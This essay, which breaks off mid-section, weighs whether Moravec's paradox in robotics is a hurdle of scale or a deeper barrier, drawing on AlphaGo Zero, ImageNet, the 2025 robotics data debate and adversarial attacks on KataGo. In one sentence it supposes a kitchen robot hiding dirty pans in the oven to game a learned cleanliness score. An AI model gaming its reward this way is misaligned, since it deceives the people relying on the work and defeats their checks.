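# Moravec's Paradox: Temporary Hurdle of Scale or Fundamental Barrier?

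## What Moravec's paradox says, and what "temporary" and "fundamental" could mean

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, were easy for computers, while perception and movement, which people manage without thinking, were hard. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to get them to perceive and move about as well as a one-year-old.

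Computers later beat the best human players at chess and then at Go. Roboticists disagree about whether more data and computing power will solve seeing, walking and handling objects in the same way, or whether the physical world poses a different kind of difficulty. People usually ask whether the gap is temporary or fundamental, but those two words cover at least four separate claims, so someone can easily defend one while an opponent attacks another.

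### The robots behind the remark

Moravec had been making the point for a decade before the book. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, described what programs could do at the time. A chess program from Northwestern University had won the Minnesota Open in 1977, and a system from MIT was in many ways better at algebra and calculus than most people experienced in those fields. Programs that worked from camera images could do tasks like deciding whether a screw was at the end of a shaft.

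The contrast was clearest in robots that had to do both kinds of work. Shakey, which the research institute SRI built around 1970, had a planning program that could work out how to get a block off a platform by finding a ramp, pushing it against the platform, driving up it and shoving the block off. But according to Moravec's *Robots That Rove* (1984), the physical robot only ever carried out this plan piecemeal. Its vision program took about an hour to find a block and a ramp, and it worked only in surroundings with clean walls and a few large, smooth objects.

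The Stanford Cart, Moravec's doctoral project, had to navigate ordinary clutter. It moved one meter at a time, and before each move a mainframe computer processed the camera images for about fifteen minutes. Crossing a large room took about five hours, which was as long as the batteries lasted. By 1984 a successor called Neptune could do it in under an hour. The gap between reasoning and physical skill remained in 1991. Carnegie Mellon had by then produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level but needed someone to type in the moves. Moravec (1991) reported in *The Universal Robot* that robotics could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces.

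Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had run into the same trouble at MIT in the late 1960s. They and their students spent several years building a robot that could stack children's blocks, using a television camera and a mechanical hand with touch and pressure sensors at its fingertips. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, including some to find the edges of the blocks and others to pick out the hand in the picture. When the vision programs did badly, the team added more programs to check by touch that a block was where it seemed to be. Even stopping the robot from reusing a block that was already part of the tower was a separate problem. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) concluded that many everyday problems are more complicated than the puzzles adults think of as hard, and that we are "least aware of what our minds do best". He argued that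 conscious attention comes in mainly when something fails, so people notice simple processes that go badly and overlook complicated ones that go well. This makes them poor judges of which of their own skills are simple.

Rodney Brooks, another MIT roboticist, put some of the blame on early researchers. He said they took intelligence to be whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", which excluded tasks like telling a coffee cup from a chair. The psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the paradox in 1994 as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

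### Why the old skills are the hard ones

Minsky's point explains why people misjudged the difficulty. Moravec used evolution to explain where the difficulty comes from. In 1984 he argued that animals have been refining sensing and muscle control for a billion years and common-sense reasoning for perhaps a million, while deep abstract thought is a cultural invention a few thousand years old (elsewhere he allowed up to a hundred thousand). Natural selection has therefore had ample time to organize large parts of the brain for the older skills. Nobody counts these skills as feats because every human and most animals have them. Abstract thought is new and the brain does it badly, but this was not obvious until there were computers to compare the brain with.

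Moravec illustrated the argument with addition. He estimated that if neurons were rewired into an efficient adding circuit, one hundred-millionth of a brain's neurons could sum a thousand numbers a second, and a whole brain wired that way would outperform an average computer of 1984 by a factor of a hundred thousand. People add slowly because they use neural circuits that evolved for other purposes. In seeing and moving, he thought, the brain already works about as efficiently as that imaginary adder. So a computer that beats people at arithmetic is beating them at something they do very inefficiently, while a computer with a camera is competing with brain tissue working near its best. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) made the same point about clerks, who find paperwork tiring mostly because of everything they have to shut out, from the feel of the chair to the noise down the hall.

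Moravec introduced the 1991 version of his evolutionary argument with the words "in hindsight", which seems right because the argument fits a pattern that researchers had already seen. It gives a rough ordering of skills but not the size of the gaps between them. Arvind Narayanan calls the argument flawed in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, and the researcher Ege Erdil has proposed a revision of it.

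Moravec did not think the paradox put any skill permanently out of reach. The "impossible" in the 1988 sentence applies to the computers of the day, which he believed were about a million times too slow for perception. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. The flood had long since covered the lowlands of arithmetic and rote memory, and had reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the peaks, which were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century. The 1991 essay also gives an order in which robots would develop, starting with machines that have the senses and movement of a reptile, followed by ones that learn like mammals, then ones that model their world like primates, and finally ones that reason like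 people.

### How people teach robots now

Moravec expected the first generally useful robots to run software that programmers had written for each job. In 1991 he listed neural nets among the fads that produce simple demonstrations and then get stuck on real problems. Much factory automation still consists of robots replaying fixed motions, but neural nets became the dominant approach in research, and most of the current debate is about robots that learn.

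Such a robot learns a policy, the function that turns what it senses (camera images and joint positions) into what it does next (motor commands). Engineers used to divide this into stages, with separate programs to find the object, plan a path for the arm and close the gripper. End-to-end learning instead trains one network from raw input to final output. It became practical for robots working from camera images around 2015, according to the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (AEI Team, 2026).

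Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. Many of these come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. The known weakness of copying is that small errors compound. A slightly wrong movement leaves the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Even if errors didn't compound, a policy with a one percent chance of a slip at each step would get through a hundred steps without a slip only about 37 percent of the time. One remedy, a method called DAgger, lets the learner act, collects the situations it gets into, and has an expert label the right action for each.

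Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The robot tries things, a score measures the result, and training shifts the policy toward actions that scored well. Since this can take many attempts, and failed ones can break things, researchers often run them in simulation. In 1991, Moravec gave the example of a robot that has to make beef Stroganoff in an unfamiliar kitchen. It first makes the dish many times in a simulated kitchen, and whenever its simulated elbow hits a cabinet, the software lowers the score of the movement that led to the collision. A policy trained in simulation often performs worse in the physical world, a problem called the sim-to-real gap. Researchers try to narrow this gap by varying the simulated lighting, textures and physics so widely that real conditions fall within the range.

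Until recently, all this usually produced one skill on one type of robot. Two newer kinds of model are meant to be more general. A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a model pretrained on images and text, mostly from the internet. Engineers train it further on robot data until it outputs movements. Because it starts with broad knowledge of what things are called and what they look like, it can often act on a spoken or written request about an object that was not in its robot data. A world-action model is a policy built on a model that also predicts how the scene will change, so it can choose an action based on its expected result.

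The AEI Team think that enlarging such policies will not be enough. In their view, present models carry out a sequence of movements without diagnosing what went wrong when one fails, and the remedy is a system that plans, acts, checks the outcome and tries again. Their survey also promotes their own research program. Their claim could be mistaken for the view that the barrier is fundamental, but they are proposing a way past it.

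### Four claims in one question

To take a match from a matchbox, a person steadies the box, pushes the tray out with a fingertip, works one match loose and lifts it, mostly by feel. Handling objects with a hand or gripper is called manipulation, and skill at it is called dexterity. Suppose a robot with two cameras and a simple gripper fails at this task half the time. What might someone mean by calling this problem temporary or fundamental?

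They might mean that it is a hurdle of scale, which present methods will overcome with more data and compute. On this view, if engineers record many more demonstrations with many kinds of matchbox and train a larger network on them, failures will become rare without any new methods.

Or they might think that this would work in principle but be too expensive or slow to be practical, which is a cost barrier. Perhaps the robot needs ten million demonstrations for matchboxes, nearly as many again for blister packs, and as many again for shoelaces, so each problem can be solved but nobody will pay to do it.

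A method barrier is a difficulty that no amount of the present kind of data and compute can overcome. When the gripper closes on the pile, its fingers hide the matches from the cameras. The images may then look the same whether the gripper holds one match firmly or two loosely, even though the two cases require different movements. Training the policy on more of these images would not enable it to distinguish the cases. The robot would need something new, such as tactile sensing (measuring contact, pressure, slip and vibration at its surface), a different hand or a different learning algorithm.

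Last, a barrier in principle would mean that no machine could ever take a match from a box, whatever its sensors, body or training.

Some simple mathematics makes the differences sharper. Researchers often summarize progress with a scaling law, a fitted curve relating error or success to the amount of data, compute or model size. Suppose the failure rate E at the matchbox task depends on the number of demonstrations N like this:

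E = c + k / N^a

Here k is a constant that sets the starting level, a determines how fast failures fall as data grow, and c is the failure rate that remains no matter how much data is added. If c is practically zero, enough data will eventually make failures as rare as needed, and the question is how much that data costs. Going from one failure in ten to one in a thousand takes 10,000 times as many demonstrations if a is 0.5. If a is 0.1, it takes 10^20 times as many, which is a cost barrier on any budget. The factor of 10,000 could be a hurdle if a demonstration costs a hundredth of a cent, or a cost barrier if it costs ten dollars, so the line between the two depends on prices. A method barrier is an unacceptably high c that would drop if the sensors, the hand or the algorithm changed. A barrier in principle is a c that nothing could lower.

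The barrier in principle can be set aside, because people take matches out of boxes and human bodies are physical systems, so some physical system can do it. Moravec argued this way in 1978, saying that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. It is hard to find a serious author who claims that machines could never have physical skill. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky set out to answer skeptics who doubted that a machine could be creative, understand anything or be aware of itself, rather than that it could pick things up. Moravec described critics who believe that computation lacks some special principle of the human mind, but they too were complaining that machines lack comprehension.

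The existence of human hands shows that some combination of body, senses and learning is good enough, but not whether a two-fingered gripper, a pair of cameras and a set of recordings is such a combination. Moravec's favorite comparison was with flight, which birds and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. He observed that flight is very hard without enough power for the weight, and gave Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft as an example. He took this as a lesson about computing power, that with enough of it, anything will fly. The same history can also be read as showing that flight needed a different kind of engine, since a bigger steam engine is also heavier, and the Wright brothers' airplane had a gasoline engine.

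The words "temporary" and "fundamental" fit the three remaining claims badly. Someone who believes in a method barrier may call it fundamental because more of the same will not help, yet still expect it to be gone in two years if someone develops the right robot fingertip. A hurdle of scale is temporary by definition, but it could last thirty years if the data come in slowly.

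## The case that data and compute will be enough, as they were in Go

People who see physical skill as a hurdle of scale mostly argue from precedent. In one field after another, general learning methods with more data and computing power have beaten programs built on human knowledge. The physical world is also full of regularities that a network could learn, such as how cups fall when dropped and cloth creases where someone pinches it. So, they argue, enough learning should produce robots that see, move and handle things well, and should beat hand-designed methods in robotics too.

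Some people who hold this view expect progress to be slow. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, called robotics the "final frontier of the bitter lesson" but predicted that progress on specific tasks would be slow, as it has been for self-driving cars. In the newsletter essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist who used to favor hand-designed planning came round to the view that data and compute will "eventually" be enough.

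### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay the same. If it did, almost the only way to improve a program would be to write in what people know about the problem. But computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Sutton argued that hand-written knowledge eventually stops helping and can even get in the way, and that breakthroughs come from methods that can use any amount of computation. The two he named are search, which tries many possible sequences of moves, and learning.

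In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the US defense research agency, statistical methods that did much more computation beat entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Over the following decades, statistics came to dominate the processing of written language as well. Large language models, which work without hand-written rules of grammar, have since taken this further than Sutton could report in 2019.

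Sutton's main examples (chess, Go, speech and vision) are all successes, picked with hindsight, and none involves a machine moving anything. But he does not limit the lesson to these fields. He lists "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" among the things researchers should stop trying to build into AI systems, and these are much of what a roboticist's equations describe.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

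In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other and can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned first from the games of human experts, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, using a method that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

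A single neural network takes in the position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the winner on a scale from −1 to +1. At the start its weights are random, so both are worthless. Before each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favoring moves that the network gives a high probability, that have turned out well so far or that the search has seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a position that the search has not examined, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update its estimate of every move along the way. The program then converts the number of times the search visited each move into a new set of probabilities, π. Because π comes from looking ahead, it usually picks much stronger moves than p does.

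The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules give the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those the search produced. The third keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorize particular games. The network learns to predict, without searching, what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search then starts from better predictions and finds better moves, which become the next training targets.

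In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It learned faster at first and remained better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. This result counts against citing Go as a reason to record more demonstrations for robots, because the strongest Go program learned without human demonstrations. The precedent instead supports learning from experience. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* reaches a similar conclusion, predicting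 that teleoperation data will run out and that robots will have to improve by collecting their own.

How far this was a victory for computing power is also debatable. David Silver, who led the project, told reporters that "algorithms matter much more" than big data and massive computation, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. AlphaGo Zero needed only four of Google's AI chips to play a match, while its predecessor had used 48. But training took far more computation. At 0.4 seconds a move and perhaps 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games played one after another would take about 12 years, so DeepMind must have run some 1,500 of them at once. Better algorithms have since reduced the computation needed. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a program that trained for five months on seven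 graphics processors, without using search, and reached about the level of the original AlphaGo.

### Image recognition gave way in 2012

Image recognition is a better precedent for robots than Go because it was one of the original examples of Moravec's paradox, as Shakey's slow search for a block showed. For decades, engineers designed the features that a vision program looked for, such as edges, simple solid shapes, or small distinctive patches that the program could match between two photographs of the same thing.

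The change came in a yearly contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs from the web. Entrants had about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's top five guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network they had trained for about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. By 2015 the winning error rate was below 4 percent, while a person who had practiced the task got about 5 percent wrong.

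Kunihiko Fukushima had published a forerunner of this type of network in 1980. By 2012 the main changes were more labeled photographs and faster hardware, so the hurdle had been mostly one of scale. The networks still contained some human knowledge, as Sutton acknowledges. They use convolution, applying the same small pattern detectors all over the image, which builds in the assumption that a cup looks the same in the left corner as in the right. Brooks emphasized this in his reply to Sutton. AlphaGo Zero later used an architecture from image recognition, and Silver and colleagues found that this choice alone added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four.

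Learning at scale worked for vision even though vision had no exact rules or perfect simulator. That should lower confidence that the messiness of the physical world is itself a barrier. But vision had advantages that robot control lacks. People had already taken the photographs and put them online, and a label takes only seconds to add. Mislabeling one photograph also doesn't change the next, whereas a robot that knocks over a glass has to deal with the spill. Moravec's sentence was about both perception and mobility, and the 2012 result concerns only perception.

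### The debate of 2025

In May 2025 the International Conference on Robotics and Automation, the field's largest research meeting, ended with a debate on whether data will solve robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation*, a summary published in *Science Robotics* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), describes the subject as "model-free methods that use large sets of demonstration data" to train the networks that control robots. Here "model" means mathematics that people write down, such as equations for motion and force.

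Daniela Rus of MIT argued for data. She said that physics provides clean models of controlled environments, but that its assumptions fail outside them. Her group puts sensors on volunteers who chop vegetables and pour liquids in a test kitchen, and records their joint and muscle movements, where they look and how hard their fingertips press. According to *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, an account from MIT CSAIL, which Rus directs, robots trained on such recordings learn to recover when an ingredient slips. Rus also wanted the data to cover rare situations that a programmer would fail to anticipate.

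Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, showed a two-armed robot with simple grippers coring and slicing apples. The apples differed in size, shape and firmness, and the robot adjusted its grip and cuts to each one. Engineers used to program by hand how a robot should recover from mistakes. As Tedrake's team added demonstrations across several tasks, robots began to recover in ways nobody had programmed. Tedrake called this "common sense for dexterous tasks" and said the same had happened in language and vision.

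On the other side, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT said that without models, engineers risk building systems that work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where safety is at stake. Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland pointed out that robot data are scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. She said that robots, like students, need good examples more than they need many, and that a system learns only from data that differ from what it already has. Frank Park of Seoul National University wanted to build in principles of motion, force and compliance (how a limb gives way when something pushes it). He objected to the cost of collecting data and running huge data centers, and warned that a system that handles more than 99 percent of cases can still fail catastrophically in the rest.

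The two accounts of Animesh Garg's part differ. MIT CSAIL presents Garg, of Georgia Tech, as an advocate of a hybrid approach who described robots trained only on raw data struggling with unusual cases that a physics-informed model could have anticipated. According to *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a roboticist's notes on the recording, Garg opened by arguing for data, saying that it gives a fragmented field a common foundation and that empirical work has to come before theory, or researchers end up in "analysis paralysis". The accounts can both be right, because according to the same notes, the organizers assigned three speakers to each side for the opening pitches, and all six then moved toward their own opinions, which were much closer together. Most of the audience reportedly leaned toward "false".

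When someone asked how much fluid dynamics a bird knows, Billard answered that the bird has a model in its brain, but conceded that it isn't written in equations. If a model can take that form, a trained network can contain one too, and Tedrake would have little to object to. The dispute is then about whether engineers should write the model or have a network learn it. Synthetic training data blur that distinction because, as an audience member pointed out, they come from a simulator, which is a model that somebody wrote.

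The case for data was also narrower than the motion. Tedrake said that robots will need sensors for force and touch, and that solving robotics may take decades and will probably require both data and models. Rus thought that transformers, the networks behind large language models, are unsuitable for robots and recommended a different type. Both argued for learning, but neither claimed that present sensors and networks need only more data. Two of the strongest advocates of data therefore expect at least some method barriers. The apple robot is evidence that recovery from errors can come from demonstrations, although MIT CSAIL doesn't report its success rate or the number of demonstrations.

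### What a kitchen lacks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate, because its programmers had given it the rules and a way of representing the board. Silver and colleagues themselves list everything they built in. The program was given the complete rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. Its input had the same grid structure as the board, and its programmers used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.

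A robot clearing up after dinner has few of the advantages that AlphaGo Zero had. Nobody can write down exactly how a wet plate will slide on a stack of other plates. AlphaGo Zero's searches ran through more than a trillion simulated steps in three days with no risk of damage, but simulators of contact and soft materials are only approximate. Unlike a Go program, which has access to the whole board, the robot relies on a camera that cannot see behind the milk or tell whether the lid is screwed on. A program can also determine the winner of a Go game by counting, whereas people disagree about when a kitchen is clean.

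Learned world models, networks that predict what will happen next, could supply part of this. MuZero, another DeepMind program, reached a superhuman level at Go without being given the rules. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places it last in the series of programs that began with AlphaGo. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves and searched within those predictions, so exact rules are not essential. But it learned to predict by playing as many real games of Go as it needed, and the game software reported the winner each time. A robot's world model has to learn from recordings or physical attempts, so it can reduce the amount of real experience the robot needs but cannot replace that experience. Searching within a learned model can also select actions that the model has mistakenly rated highly.

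Hidden information does not by itself prevent this approach from working. Programs have beaten professionals at poker, where players cannot see each other's cards. But the cards in a deck are known in advance, and nobody has a complete list of what a kitchen might contain. Cleaning a kitchen also has no winner, as a game of Go does. A second network could score photographs of the finished kitchen, but the robot may then learn to get a high score by hiding the dirty pans in the oven. DeepMind's Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, expected similar techniques to help with other "structured problems" and suggested protein folding, energy use and new materials, which are more like Go than housework is.

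The contrast looks largest when measured in bits. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so a position takes 361 × log₂ 3, or about 572 bits. A modest color camera records 640 × 480 pixels, at 24 bits each, 30 times a second. That is about 221 million bits a second, enough to describe about 387,000 Go positions.

The raw bit rate is poor evidence that kitchen tasks are hard, however, because most of those bits are redundant. Neighboring pixels tend to be alike, and a wall looks the same from one frame to the next. Ordinary video compression shrinks such a stream around a hundredfold with little visible loss. Many tasks need far less information than even the compressed stream contains. A mug's position and orientation can be described with six numbers, or 96 bits at 16 bits each, which is less than a Go position takes. Networks are also good at extracting the information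 a task needs. The 2012 network took in images of about 1.2 million bits and reduced each to one of 1,000 labels, which is about 10 bits.

A better comparison is between the information a task depends on and the information the network receives. In Go, the position of one stone can decide the game, and the network receives the position of every stone. In a kitchen, the important information may be a few pixels showing a crack in a glass. The network has to learn to pick these out from millions of others, and more data should help with that. But, as in the matchbox problem, the image may not show the weight of a pan the robot hasn't lifted yet, or the first moment of slip under a fingertip.

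### What "solved" means in Go

By the usual measure, machines won at Go long ago. When the world's strongest professional, Shin Jinseo, played the program KataGo in 2026, he received a two-stone head start and a time advantage, because, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains, people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. (With that help, Shin won 2–1.)

Much weaker players can beat KataGo if they know the right trick. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to defeat it. The attacker practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. Trained with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, the attacker won over 97 percent of games against it at superhuman settings, and 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million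 positions per move. Yet amateurs easily beat the attacker. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

In response, KataGo's developer, David Wu, added ring positions to its training, and the new version stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained the attacker a little further, raising its win rate against the defended program from 0 to 92 percent (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). Another attacker won 56 percent of games against the strongest KataGo network of May 2024, which searched 65,536 positions per move.

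Tseng and colleagues also tried an arms race, in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender rarely lost to attackers it had already trained against. But a new attacker, trained with under 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, and 4 percent when it searched 4,096. The last attacker from the arms race did better against deep search, winning 42 percent of games even when the defender searched 65,536 positions. Some people had suspected that convolution caused the weakness, since it concentrates on local patterns and a ring can span the whole board. So the team built a strong Go program on a transformer instead, and a ring attack beat it in 78 percent of games.

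Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success by combining the two types of network, which cut the attacks' success rate from 70 to 24 percent. However, they measured this on 24 existing attack games, and the earlier defenses had also looked good until someone trained a new attacker. KataGo switched to transformers in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is a gain in ordinary strength, and it may or may not help against an opponent looking for weaknesses.

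Wu explained the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng and colleagues' work. Rings are rare in KataGo's games against itself and have an enormous number of variants, so the network trains on too few of them. Its knowledge of ordinary fights does not transfer well enough to rings, though human players find many of these variants simple.

Running the same self-play for longer would do little to fix this, although it looks like a shortage of data and so a hurdle of scale, because two copies of KataGo seldom build rings. Someone has to notice the gap and change where the data come from, and even then Tseng and colleagues kept finding new variants of the attack that worked. These problems arose even though data for Go are very easy to generate.

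The comparison with robots is imperfect, because household robots don't face an opponent trained to defeat them. Odd situations in a kitchen arise by accident, and accidents are much less efficient than an attacker at finding weak spots. They still add up, which was Park's point about the last fraction of a percent. A Go program that loses one game in 100,000 to a strange position is still far better than any human. But if a million household robots each did 100 tasks a day and failed seriously at the same rate, there would be 1,000 serious failures a day.

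## The case that the physical world keeps revealing new difficulties

People who doubt that data and compute will be enough often describe solving one problem only to find another. They get a robot to find an object reliably, but then it fails to grip the object. After they fix the grip, the robot spills what it is carrying. If this pattern continues, steady progress on the known problems may never give robots human skill.

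*Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020), an essay by one of Google's roboticists, examines the opening of a resealable packet of dates. The author filmed the task, which took 36 seconds, and counted about 14 motor and cognitive skills in the recording, including judging from experience how hard to pull, adjusting the grip when the packet slipped, and forcing the seal apart with the thumb knuckles when it wouldn't give. The author had noticed none of this at the time. Google's teams had spent two to three years on a system that could pick up almost any object, which is roughly one of the 14 skills. At that rate, a team working on the other 13 one at a time would need 26 to 39 years, and would still have to combine them.

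The essay mainly criticizes a way of programming in which engineers split "make dinner" into steps with clear boundaries and call on a learned model for the hard ones, although the author's phrase "irredeemably complex" for physical reality sounds like a claim about a permanent barrier. In the video of the dates, it is unclear where one grasp ends and the next begins. The estimate of 26 to 39 years also assumes that engineers build each skill separately. The author later favored end-to-end learning, where that assumption doesn't hold. So the essay argues for a method barrier for software that people divide up by hand, and for a hardware barrier, since the author thought no robot on the market in 2020 could do a household's cooking.

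### What happens before the learning starts

Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* challenges the learning approach itself. Figure and Tesla, which build humanoid robots, plan to train them largely on video of people using their hands, hoping to repeat the success of end-to-end learning in speech recognition, image labeling and language. Brooks, whose own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, accepts that these were great successes. He objects that in all three cases engineers had already put the raw signal into a form that suited learning, based on how people hear, see or write.

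To process speech, a computer typically measures a microphone's signal 16,000 times a second. It boosts the high frequencies, which help to distinguish consonants, and cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, or 400 measurements each. A Fourier transform then calculates each frame's energy at each frequency, and further steps group the frequencies into bands, which the network learns from. Much of this processing goes back to telephone engineers, who wanted to fit more calls on a wire and had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs.

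A camera sends its pixels one after another. In a picture 640 pixels wide, a pixel arrives 640 places after the one directly above it, so software has to put the pixels back into a grid before applying convolution, the technique behind the 2012 ImageNet result. Fukushima took the idea of convolution from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.

Language models receive text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words such as "ing" and "pre", from a vocabulary of around 50,000. The model turns each token into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3). Tokens that people use in similar ways get similar numbers.

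People can record voices, pictures and writing and reproduce them for someone on another continent, but nobody can do this with touch, such as what a cook's fingertips feel while opening a jar. Engineers have therefore never had to work out which parts of the sensation matter. Brooks thinks that trying to teach robots dexterity without this knowledge is "probably dumb" and an expensive mistake.

His premise about engineered inputs is weaker than it was. Software chooses the tokens by counting which strings of letters are common, and training sets the numbers that represent them, as he acknowledges. Much of the input stage for text is therefore already learned. Some language models read raw bytes instead of tokens, though they usually need more computation, and some speech networks learn directly from the sound wave. In vision, Google researchers introduced a transformer in 2020 that cuts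 a picture into square patches and has to learn how they relate. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on hundreds of millions.

Extra data made up for the structure that engineers had left out of the vision transformer, as Sutton would expect. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, draws the same lesson from language models, where architecture has mostly mattered less since GPT-2 than data, training objectives and scale. Vedder expects robot learning to go the same way. But a robot model trained on few recordings would benefit from built-in structure, as the vision transformer would have when it had seen only a million pictures, and nobody knows what that structure should be for touch.

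A network can also learn from sound that hasn't been divided into frequency bands, but it still needs a microphone. Better learned inputs would not answer this part of the argument, because it concerns what the robot records. When a reader suggested that robots could use infrared, ultrasound and other signals in place of human-like touch, Brooks replied that he had nothing against such solutions, but was arguing that ordinary color cameras alone would not be enough. This limitation is a method barrier that better sensors could remove.

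Six years earlier, in *A Better Lesson* (March 2019), Brooks had objected mostly to the effort, power and money that learning requires. He replied to Sutton that learning shifts human effort without eliminating it. For example, one vision network classified a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45-mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red in any light. Tens of millions of training pictures had not taught the network to do this. Engineers could collect and label pictures that would, but Brooks thought they would then be supplying the knowledge themselves in another form. He also noted that a self-driving car's computers used 2,500 watts, compared with the brain's 20, and warned that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks.

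The expense shut out universities, but progress continued because companies paid. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), Brooks described technology companies spending tens of billions of dollars in both fields. In 2019 he had underestimated how much they would be willing to spend. The power problem is harder to solve with money, because a small robot has to carry its own battery.

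### Whether robots are learning the right thing

Brooks also thinks that robots with perfect data would still be learning the wrong thing. The usual policy reacts only to the current sensor readings. People, he suspects, often follow a plan and use their senses to adjust it. Someone taking a match from a box who feels it slip presses harder and carries on with the same step. The difference is easy to write down:

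Direct policy: a = π(y)

Plan adjusted by sensing: a = π(y, k), with k′ = δ(y, k)

Here y is the sensor reading, a is the action and k is the current step of the plan. The rule δ determines from the reading whether the plan stays in that step or moves to another, k′. Brooks offers this tentatively, based on personal experience and some research on human touch.

The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because a network with memory can store something like k without anyone specifying the steps. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* (2026), the newest model from the startup Physical Intelligence can remember up to 15 minutes of its own activity by condensing its observations into text. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, wants robot companies to concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and expects general AI companies to supply the long-range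 planning. Understanding AI doubts that planning and execution can be separated so neatly, because people often change the plan after learning something halfway through a step. For example, a cook who discovers while handling the onions that they are rotten needs a different recipe.

This points to another method barrier, which researchers are already working on. In the August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, or longer if one step is especially hard. By that estimate, the barrier he describes would be temporary but slow to overcome. It is unclear when that period began, though, since robots that combined plans with sensing, such as Shakey, existed long before 2025.

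### Software that has to act on the world

Another argument compares a robot's surroundings to global mutable state, meaning stored values that any part of a program can change at any time. Programmers try to avoid such state because it makes faults very hard to trace. A chess program keeps the position in memory, and the position changes only when someone makes a move. A robot, however, has to work in a room that people and pets rearrange, using sensors that show only part of it and motors that carry out commands only approximately.

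Control engineers describe the situation with two equations:

x′ = f(x, u, w)

y = h(x, v)

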